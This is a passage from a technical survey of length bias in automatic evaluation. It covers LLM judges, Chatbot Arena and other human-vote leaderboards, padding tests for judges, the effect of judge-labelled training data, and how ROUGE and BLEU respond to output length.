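A regression can also attribute losses to short answers when the cause is poor quality. To test this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The manipulated system won only 3.7% of comparisons, but a simple version of the regression predicted a 25.9% win rate at equal length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the prediction to 12.2%. Auditors should therefore read a sample of a system's shortest answers before attributing its low score to length bias.

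Telling every system how long its answer may be is another way to see how much a ranking depends on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many benchmark prompts leave the desired length unclear. It added a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts. The shortest answer from three strong models set the limit and served as the baseline, and answers over the limit lost automatically. The GPT-4 Turbo preview won 29.9% of its comparisons with the baseline, and Llama 3 70B had the highest win rate of the tested models, at 38.5%.

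This reversal happened mostly because GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the length limit more often, on 46.1% of prompts compared with 10.2% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo won with about 55% of its answers that stayed within the limit, and Llama with about 43%, although the two sets of prompts differ. The judge never saw the limit, so these figures don't correct for its preference for length.

### Length in human votes

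Chatbot Arena lets visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, measured how much length influenced these votes. It added answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists as features in the Bradley-Terry regression. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

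| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of decided votes. Controlling for formatting barely changed the length coefficient, but controlling for length cut the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

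Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 15th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 8th, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 11th to 8th. The latest ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but Grok-2 fell from a shared 2nd place to 4th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so something else, such as an explanation of the reasoning behind an answer, may raise both length and quality. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression, which could also affect votes.

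LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* included a scorer that always picks the longer answer, which shows how well length alone can predict votes. On hard prompts, this rule matched 59.8% of Arena votes, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o, one of the best LLM judges tested. Two large reward models, with 340 billion and 27 billion parameters, did worse than the rule, at 59.3% and 56.6%.

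The rule was much worse at ranking chatbots. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o's. A preference can affect many individual votes but partly cancel out across a leaderboard if every system sometimes writes the longer answer. Length did not indicate correctness either. On five benchmarks with checkable answers, the rule averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing, and on programming tasks it scored 31%. These prompts differ from ordinary chat, so the figures do not show that the voters were wrong.

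Newer votes show a similar pattern. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes by users of the company's chat application, who were occasionally offered a second answer from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw rates include any quality advantage of models that write longer answers. When the report's regression controlled only for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from a tie for second to a tie for first.

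Users also favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate waiting with careful thought. Longer answers tend to take longer to load, so either preference could partly explain the other.

### Where judges and people disagree

People also favor longer answers, so a judge that copied their preferences would have a positive length coefficient too. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether LLM judges favor length more than people do. In the first experiment, GPT-4 compared answers that one small model had written to each of three creative-writing prompts. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Saito and colleagues note that the longer answers may have been better.

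On Anthropic's human preference data, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed with people much more often when people had chosen the longer answer than when they had chosen the shorter one. The gap in agreement rates was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

Even a judge that favored length only as much as humans do would show part of such a gap. Suppose two people each choose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, the rate in Zhao and colleagues' Anthropic data, and do so independently. The second agrees with the first 58% of the time when the first chooses the longer answer, and 42% of the time when the first chooses the shorter one. Their gap is 0.16 although they favor length equally. If the pairs in this experiment were similar, GPT-4's gap was about twice what an equal preference can explain, which supports the conclusion that it favored length more than the annotators did.

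Counting disagreements in both directions avoids this problem. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) did this in *LFQA-HP-1M* for questions that need an explanation of several sentences. They asked each judge about every pair three times and took the majority verdict.

| Judge | People shorter, judge longer | People longer, judge shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 | 77 |
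| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 | 64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 | 33 |

The judges' accuracies imply that each was tested on roughly 1,370 pairs. GPT-4o therefore chose the longer answer about 6 percentage points more often than people did, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 5 and Llama 4 Scout about 2. Llama's difference could be due to chance, since one that large would occur about 11% of the time if Llama and people favored length equally. For the other two judges, the probability is well below 1%.

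These differences are modest, and the human preferences may partly reflect where they were collected. About 70% of the sampled pairs come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more votes despite being posted later. Readers there may reward a short, witty reply that would not help someone who needs an explanation. All three judges have also been superseded, so their figures may not hold for the newest models.

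*AudioJudge* (2025) tested for length bias in models that judge spoken chatbot answers, using pairs that people had rated as ties in quality. All the models significantly preferred the longer answer, but their rankings of the chatbots still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the preference did not consistently help particular chatbots. Length bias changes a ranking mainly when the systems are close in quality and differ in answer length.

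In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges favored longer answers to some degree, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. But all five chose a complete answer over a truncated copy in 88% to 100% of cases. Because judges differ in their length preferences, replacing a benchmark's judge may lower the scores of wordy systems even if their answers haven't changed, so the benchmark's maintainers should repeat the audit for the new judge.

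LLM judges can also be tested against standards other than agreement with people. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. When accuracy and other qualities were scored separately, LLM judgments improved, particularly on facts, but crowdworkers' ratings did not improve significantly. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. Style covers more than length, so neither result measures length bias alone, but both are reasons for developers to report results from a test with an answer key alongside a win rate.

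### Training on a judge's preferences

The bias can spread to new models when developers train them on preference pairs labeled by a judge. Judges are attractive because they cost less than human labelers; Saito and colleagues paid about $0.05 per GPT-4 verdict and cite an estimate of $0.75 for a human one. They warn that a model trained on a judge's labels may learn to write needlessly long answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* makes the same argument about human labels. Among its human-ranked training pairs whose answers differed by roughly ten words or more, people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time.

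A small difference between a judge's preference for length and people's can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 58% of pairs and the judge chooses it in 64%, a difference similar to GPT-4o's above. A reward model whose only input was which answer is longer would score the longer one 0.32 points higher if trained on the human labels and 0.58 points higher if trained on the judge's. If the SFT model writes a long and a short answer equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes the long one about 25 times as often as the short one under the first reward and about 315 times as often under the second. In practice, reward models also learn other features and training stops early, so the policies would differ less.

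Mixing the judge's labels with labels from other sources may not be enough to keep the judge's bias out of a model. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, less than 1% biased data was enough to inject a significant format bias during training.

Human votes on the trained policies provide a partial check. LMArena had nine reward models choose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on each model's choices, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Reward models that predicted human preferences more accurately tended to produce policies that people liked better. This relationship weakened slightly when the researchers controlled for length and formatting, but the relationship between reward models' accuracy on checkable answers and people's votes did not. The policies therefore probably learned some style from the preference-like labels.

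That experiment used reward models to choose the answers, so it doesn't show how much more a judge's labels lengthen a policy's answers than human labels do. A developer can estimate this before training by having people label a few hundred of the judge's pairs and comparing the length heuristic accuracy of the two sets of labels. The direct test is to train one policy on each set, with the same pairs and settings, and compare the lengths of their answers.

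## Testing judges with padding, repetition and filler

A benchmark audit can show that a judge tends to choose longer answers, but those answers may also be better. A padding test avoids most of this problem. The tester lengthens an answer without adding content, then asks the judge to compare it with the original.

### How to run the test

1. Select a few hundred answers on different subjects and write a padded version of each.
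2. Count the words to confirm that each padded version is longer, and read a sample to check for new facts or mistakes.
3. Give the judge both versions and allow a tie. Repeat with the order reversed.
4. Record how often the judge chooses the padded version, the original and a tie.
5. As a control, cut some complete answers to less than half their length and have the judge compare each with its complete version.

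A single figure summarizes the fourth step:

net preference = share of verdicts for the padded version − share of verdicts for the original

Net preference for the padded version ranges from −1 to 1. A judge that scores only content should get zero, or slightly less if it counts the padding as a flaw. A net preference of +0.40 can mean that the padded version won 70% of comparisons and lost 30%, or that it won 50%, lost 10% and tied the rest, so testers should report all three shares. Without ties, the standard error is about 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.05 for 400.

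Reversing the order of the answers is important because a judge can favor whichever of two similar answers comes first. If the padded version always came first, such a judge would seem to prefer padding. In the order test by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 50%.

The truncated answers are used to detect judges that ignore content. A judge that guesses, or calls every pair a tie, has a net preference of zero, so it would pass if padding were the only test. The table shows the expected results for four hypothetical judges.

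| Judge | Padded against original | Complete against truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Counts words | padded wins | complete wins |
| Prefers short answers | original wins | truncated wins |
| Guesses or always declares a tie | no preference | no preference |
| Scores content | tie, or original wins | complete wins |

A judge that only counts words passes the truncation control, because the complete answer is also the longer one. For a harder control, the tester can pad the truncated answer to the length of the complete one. If the complete answer wins less often against the padded answer than against the unpadded one, padding can hide missing content from this judge.

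### The repetitive-list test of 2023

Zheng and colleagues ran an early padding test on 23 MT-bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the new list before the old one, so a list of five items, for example, became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the lengthened answer.

| Judge | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
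| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 8.7% |

All three judges always declared a tie between two identical answers. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 could therefore recognize an exact copy, but they usually gave an answer credit for repeating a list in different words.

With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test also covers only one format. A judge that rejects crude repetition can still favor ordinary answers that are longer, as versions of GPT-4 did in Saito and colleagues' experiments and on AlpacaEval.

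### Expansions and truncations

*Judging the Judges* combined a padding test with a truncation control. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded answer to each of 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction following. The expansions were meant to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The control paired each of 25 comprehensive answers with a copy cut at a sentence boundary. The full answers averaged 485 words and the copies 182.

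The table shows each judge's net preference for the longer answer in the expansion pairs under three prompts. The plain prompt asks for a verdict with reasons, and the second requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The third adds scores on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning. With this third prompt, each pair is also judged in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The last column shows how often each judge chose the complete answer over the truncated one under the plain prompt.

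| Judge | Plain prompt | Step by step | Criteria, step by step, both orders | Chose complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favored the longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. All five nearly always recognized the complete answer, so none of them ignored content. The paper concludes that the first three favor length regardless of quality, which overstates the result. A judge that only counted words would have a net preference of +1.00, but Llama chose the shorter answer or a tie in at least 28% of the pairs.

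Some of these scores could be due to chance. Assuming there were no ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer answer 31 times and the shorter one 19 times. A neutral judge would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Claude's score corresponds to choosing the longer answer 22 times and the shorter one 28 times, which is only weak evidence that it prefers concise answers.

The scores are also uncertain because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the base answer. The paper kept these pairs and counted the base answer as the longer one, so a preference for it isn't evidence of a preference for padding. A judge that chose the longer answer in all 16 would get +0.32 from them alone, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's whole score. These pairs can't fully explain the higher scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those judges' preference for real expansions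 could be much weaker than the table suggests.

Formatting may also have contributed. In a separate test with identical content, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a net preference of +0.76 for text with headings and lists over plain prose. If the expansions used more formatting than the base answers, some of the apparent preference for length was a preference for formatting. Formatting can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 favored it almost as strongly, at +0.68, and did not favor the longer answers.

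The tests ran between April and June 2025, and newer models from the same companies may behave differently. One of the paper's summary claims is that scores on expansion pairs were negative for all five judges. The paper's results contradict this, so the scores in the table are more reliable.

### Which kinds of padding still work

Three papers from 2026 tested simpler padding. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, appended repeated sentences to ten reference answers in each of four languages. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, received each pair in both orders. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same generic filler to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) inflated one of two answers with redundant but fluent text and used five open models as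 judges.

The table compares these tests with the older ones. The papers use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Padding | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer repeated | Hu and colleagues | GPT-4 preview: padded answer won less than 50% |
| Sentences repeated | KC | Qwen2.5-7B: chose padded answer in 7.5% of English, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili, and 25% of Hindi judgments |
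| List repeated in new words | Zheng and colleagues | Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5: failed on 91.3%; GPT-4: failed on 8.7% |
| Redundant fluent text | *Faithful or Fabricated?* | Five open models: 4% to 11% of outcomes moved towards the padded answer |
| Fixed generic filler | Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B: bias score 0.547; MiniMax M2 to M2.7: about 0.13 |
| Elaboration | *Judging the Judges* | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5: +0.24 to +0.44; GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4: near zero |

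Exact repetition seldom makes a judge prefer an answer. Even in Hindi, Qwen2.5-7B chose the padded version far less often than it would have by guessing. The differences between languages may be due to chance, because each figure is based on only ten answers. KC also combines several measures into a reliability score that penalizes a judge for verbosity only if it chooses the padded version more than half the time. Hindi therefore has both the highest rate of padded choices and the highest reliability score, so users of the benchmark should check the padding result separately.

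Generic filler affected the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, most. It was right on 46% of the original LLMBar pairs, which is worse than guessing. It also changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax judges. Its verdicts were so unstable that almost any change to an answer might have altered many of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are less biased but still biased.

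A tester can separate the effect of padding from this instability by giving the judge the same text again and a paraphrase of it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) included both controls. GPT-4o mini made answers longer or shorter without changing the facts, Gemini 3 Pro checked the rewrites, and a person reviewed them. Four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then decided whether each answer met a safety rubric. On average, their verdicts matched the expected ones as follows.

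| Version of the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 83% | 68% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% |
| Longer rewrite | 65% | 77% |
| Shorter rewrite | 73% | – |

On FORTRESS, a test of resistance to misuse, the paraphrases did worse than the longer rewrites, which also seemed to confuse the judges. On HarmBench, a test of harmful content, the longer rewrites did better than the unchanged text. These results give no reason to blame length rather than rewriting, though each test used only about ten answers.

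In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, fluent but redundant text influenced the judges' explanations more than their verdicts. With a plain prompt, 30% to 55% of the explanations used wording that matched the padding. A developer who trains a model on a judge's written feedback could therefore teach it a preference for padding that hardly shows in the win rate.

Current evidence that padding still works is clearest for elaboration, at least on Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used the double rewriting from *RATE* to make pairs that differ in one feature, such as length, vagueness or jargon, and compared LLM judges' preferences with people's. The judges departed most from human preferences on length and vagueness. Because people judged the same pairs, this is better evidence of bias than showing only that judges prefer expanded answers.

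None of these papers separately tests restated questions or generic caveats, although both are common in chatbot answers. A tester could add "You asked how to boil an egg" to the start of one set of answers and "Results may vary depending on your equipment" to the end of another. Caveats are harder to use as padding, because a warning that is filler in a recipe may be essential in medical advice.

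### Judges that reason before scoring

Reasoning could help a judge detect repetition in a long answer, but it could also lead the judge to find more merits in the extra text, and the evidence is mixed.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can run with or without built-in reasoning, as a judge. They took RewardBench pairs with verifiable answers, had another model make the rejected answer wordier, and measured how consistent the judge's verdicts remained.

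| RewardBench category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning tasks | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Average | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning made the judge more robust, but the judge still did worst on the padding test. With reasoning, its average consistency was above 91% in each of the other five bias tests, which included reversing the order of the answers and adding a claim that most people preferred one of them.

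In *Judging the Judges*, by contrast, asking for a step-by-step analysis did not lower any judge's preference for the longer answer. The five judges' average rose from +0.18 to +0.30, and to +0.33 with the criteria and both answer orders. GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.26. The paper suggests that more elaborate prompts may make judges see the longer answer as more thorough. Criteria such as completeness and depth of reasoning would encourage this.

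The two results are compatible because the tests reward different behavior. Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer, so a judge that reasoned could find the answer's errors and reject it despite its length. In the expansion pairs, both answers were meant to be equally good, so there was no error to find, and further analysis could only turn up reasons to prefer one of them. Built-in reasoning may also differ from prompted reasoning. Testers should therefore run both designs with the same reasoning settings they use for the benchmark.

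The wording of the prompt also affects how susceptible judges are to padding. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, judges were more susceptible to redundant text with a chain-of-thought prompt called SCoT than with any other prompt, including the plain one. With another prompt, called PBP, at most 2% of outcomes moved towards the padded answer.

A prompt that improves a judge's agreement with people may not reduce its length bias, since people may share the bias. With the prompt that included criteria and step-by-step analysis, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on MT-bench rose from 58% to 69.5%, while its preference for the longer answer in the expansion pairs moved from −0.12 to +0.14.

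### Why ordinary pairs can give a different result

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between ordinary MT-bench answers never exceeded 0.011. They recommend that developers no longer treat verbosity as a main concern when using standard pairwise prompts.

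The correlation was only 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges that favored expansions most strongly. This may be partly because ordinary answers often differ in quality, and a clear difference in quality can outweigh a preference for length like the one *AudioJudge* found among ties.

The correlations are surprisingly close to zero, though. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically give a judge that ignored length a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results are not independent, but a calculation error is also possible. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. If an analysis reverses the verdict for the second order but not the length difference, any preference for length cancels out. Checking the released data could settle whether this happened.

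Even if the correlations are correct, they cover one prompt and one benchmark, and the researchers turned off built-in reasoning in models that had it. The researchers caution against concluding that verbosity bias has disappeared. A padding test on the same 21 judges would show whether the newest models still favor added text when two answers are otherwise equal.

### Whether padding can be free of new information

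An exact repetition adds no information, but other kinds of padding can make a response more useful even if they add no new facts. For example, a second explanation in different words may help a reader who did not understand the first.

This makes elaboration the hardest kind of padding to interpret. The expansions in *Judging the Judges* are on average 114 words longer than the base answers, and few writers could add that much about a topic without explaining something. Rewriting prompts can also allow new content. Dev and colleagues allow additional explanation in their longer versions, and Fein and colleagues allow it in their triplet test.

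A tester can check whether an expansion adds facts by having a second person or model list the claims in both versions without knowing which is the original. The tester should put pairs in which the expansion has more claims into a separate group. This check doesn't catch clearer explanations, so the tester also needs people to read both versions and choose the one they would rather receive. A judge is biased to the extent that its net preference for the expansion exceeds theirs.

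*Judging the Judges* compared LLM judges with human annotators on formatting but not on length. Two annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Without the annotators' choices, the judges' preference could have seemed reasonable on the grounds that formatted text is easier to read.

Questions that can be answered with a single fact reduce the need for human ratings. Borisov and colleagues wrote minimal answers for their benchmark that already contain everything the user needs, so a tester can add background or a restatement of the question and know that the addition is unnecessary.

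## Length in summarization and translation metrics

Length distorted automatic scores long before LLM judges existed. Since the early 2000s, researchers have scored machine-written summaries and translations by comparing them with a human-written reference text. The standard metrics count shared words, so researchers can calculate from the formula how an extra sentence changes the score. Reward models and LLM judges have no such formula, which makes the older metrics useful for seeing how length bias arises.

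### ROUGE on a short and a long summary

ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the n-grams (sequences of n words) that a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. Let m be the number of shared n-grams, c the number in the summary and r the number in the reference. Then

- recall = m / r
- precision = m / c
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

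Suppose the reference is "The city will close the old bridge for urgent repairs", which has ten words. Three possible summaries get these ROUGE-1 scores:

| Summary | Words | Shared | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The city will close the bridge | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The city said on Monday that it will close the old bridge for repairs, and drivers should expect long delays | 20 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

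Recall never falls when words are added to a summary, because they can add matches but can't remove any. Precision is highest for a summary of a few safe words. F1 is lower at both extremes, but adding mostly surplus text can still raise it. Added words raise F1 whenever the fraction of them that are new matches is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, another sentence therefore raises the score if more than 20% of its words are new matches, even if none of its other words appear in the reference.

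### Fixed lengths and why they ended

Early summarization contests avoided this problem by fixing the length. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of shared evaluations, set limits in words or bytes. For example, one task in 2001 was to summarize a document in 100 words. Researchers reported ROUGE recall, and good practice was to cut every summary to the required length before scoring it. Under this rule, recall is fair because no system can gain by exceeding the limit.

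Neural summarizers largely ended the practice of evaluating summaries under a length limit. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) recounts that from 2015 on, most new systems produced summaries without a target length. In 2016, Nallapati and colleagues recommended F1 instead of recall because it can penalize longer summaries, and other researchers adopted it without further discussion. A few researchers kept a limit. *SummAE* (2019) still reported recall, but cut each summary to its first sentence and at most 20 words so that wordy models would not score higher.

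Letting the length vary is useful because readers want summaries of different lengths for different purposes. It also seemed to require new references, since evaluators had been commissioning human summaries at every length they tested. *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (2018) found that references of a single length work competitively for summaries of several lengths. This made it practical to score summaries of any length, but it did not make the scores of a 50-word summary and an 80-word summary comparable.

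### Length-matched baselines

Sun and colleagues varied the output length of four summarizers on CNN and Daily Mail articles to see how F1 changes with length. One took sentences from the start of the article, one picked sentences at random, one (TextRank) picked the most central sentences, and one was a neural model. The three simple methods produced summaries of 50 to 300 words, and the neural model covered a narrower range.

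F1 rose steeply with length and then declined slowly, and no summarizer gained from writing more than 100 words. F1 had been adopted because it was supposed to penalize length, but below 100 words, where most neural systems operate, a system could score higher just by writing more. Replacing word overlap with the similarity of numerical representations of the two texts did not solve the problem, because similarity also rose up to about 100 words and then mostly leveled off.

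Their remedy is a length-matched baseline:

normalized score = system's F1 / F1 of random sentences with the same average length

A score of 1.35 means a system does 35% better than random sentences of the same length. Sun and colleagues scored 16 systems this way, and the table shows seven of them.

| System | Mean words | F1 | Random F1 | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent extractive, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
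| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |

Summaries made of randomly chosen sentences scored five F1 points higher (on a scale of 100) at 85 words than at 43. That increase is half the ten-point gap between the best and worst of the 16 systems.

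Normalizing for length reverses some published conclusions. Many neural systems had failed to beat a baseline that uses the first three sentences of the article. That baseline also produced the longest summaries, and it falls from 4th place to 11th after normalization. The latent extractive system selects sentences, and a second version then compresses them to about half the length. Compression lowered F1, which made the system look worse, but the compressed version has the third-highest normalized score. The bottom-up system had the highest F1 and still ranks near the top after normalization, so its lead did not come from length.

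Dividing a system's score by a random baseline may favor short summaries. Sun and colleagues note that random sentences score so low at short lengths that a system can more easily beat them by a large percentage. TextRank's normalized score is 1.331 with a 50-word limit and 1.259 with a 70-word limit. TextRank picks its best sentences first, so its shorter summaries may really be more selective, but the normalization could also account for part of the gap.

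Human ratings need a similar baseline. When crowdworkers rated the opening sentences of articles for informativeness on a seven-point scale, the average rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 as the length limit increased from 50 to 110 words.

Developers also tuned their systems to the metric. Many summarizers use beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step and has settings that control length. *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that on three datasets, beam search needed longer summaries to get higher ROUGE scores. The beam search summaries averaged 82 tokens on CNN/Daily Mail and 37 on Reddit, while the reference summaries averaged 68 and 26.

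ROUGE also rises and then falls with length in LLM summaries. *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) varied the length of summaries from a GPT-4 Turbo preview by showing the model examples. ROUGE-1 was 70.1 for summaries averaging 7 words, 75.5 for 11 words and 67.7 for 16 words. It peaks at a much shorter length than in the news experiment, presumably because the references are much shorter.

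### Fourteen metrics with the quality held low

Longer summaries can score higher because their content is better. Guo and Vosoughi (2023) control for this in *Length Does Matter* by assigning each generated summary to a different article at random. Long and short summaries are then equally irrelevant to the reference, so any remaining effect of length on the score comes from the metric.

They tested 14 metrics on summaries that three neural models wrote of news articles, WikiHow guides and Reddit posts. They used a statistical model to estimate how much a metric's score changes when a summary's length rises by ten percentiles, holding the lengths of the article and the reference constant. The table gives this change in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the three summarizers.

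| Metric | News, matched | News, shuffled | WikiHow, matched | WikiHow, shuffled | Reddit, matched | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| chrF | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| BLANC | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
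| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

On news, the effect of length on ROUGE-1 is almost two thirds as large for summaries unrelated to the article as for related ones, while the effect on ROUGE-2 nearly disappears. This is probably because longer texts share more common words by accident but seldom share pairs of words. Accidental matches are even easier for chrF, which compares sequences of characters.

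BLANC scores a summary without a reference summary, by measuring how much it helps a language model predict masked words in the article. The score rises with length for real summaries but hardly at all for shuffled ones, so longer summaries seem to score higher because of their content.

BERTScore uses a language model's representations of word meaning to match each word in one text to the most similar word in the other. On news and WikiHow, it scores longer real summaries slightly higher but longer shuffled ones lower. Someone who computed the correlation on real summaries alone would see a small preference for length and miss the penalty. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that meaning becomes diluted in longer texts.

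Moving from the shortest tenth of news summaries to the longest adds about 6.5 points to ROUGE-1, which is large enough to matter. However, the shuffled test holds quality constant only at a very low level, so extra words in a good summary could affect the score differently.

Guo and Vosoughi also use their statistical model to correct scores. It predicts a score for the summary at its actual length, ŝ_g, and at the length of the reference, ŝ_r. With s as the original score,

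adjusted score = s − α × s × (ŝ_g − ŝ_r) / ŝ_g

where α sets how much of the predicted difference to remove. If a summary scores 40 and the model predicts 38 at its own length and 36 at the reference length, then an α of 0.25 lowers the score to 39.5.

They tested the correction on 14 summarizers whose output people had rated for coherence. With α at 0.25, the rank correlation between metric and human ratings rose for nine metrics, stayed the same for four and fell for ROUGE-1. The average correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.34. Sun and colleagues' random-sentence baseline raised the correlation for seven metrics but lowered it for five, and the average was 0.25.

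This is weak evidence for any single metric, since a rank correlation over 14 systems typically varies by about 0.2 by chance. Guo and Vosoughi also picked the best α using the same 14 systems. Coherence is a debatable target, because a summary can read smoothly and still omit the main point.

### BLEU's brevity penalty

BLEU, long the standard metric for machine translation, is based on precision. For n-grams of one to four words, it computes the share of the translation's n-grams that appear in a reference. It clips the counts, so a repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference. The reference about the bridge contains "the" twice, so the output "the the the the" gets a single-word precision of 2/4 instead of 4/4.

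Clipping keeps repetition from raising the score, but it doesn't penalize omission. The output "The city will close" has four single words, three pairs, two triples and one sequence of four, and all of them appear in the reference. Every precision is therefore 1, and without a further term this fragment would get a perfect score even though it omits the bridge. A system could maximize precision by translating only the phrases for which it had high confidence.

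As *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* explains, BLEU makes up for this with a brevity penalty because recall is hard to define when there are several references. Let c be the total length of the translations and r that of the references. Then

brevity penalty = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

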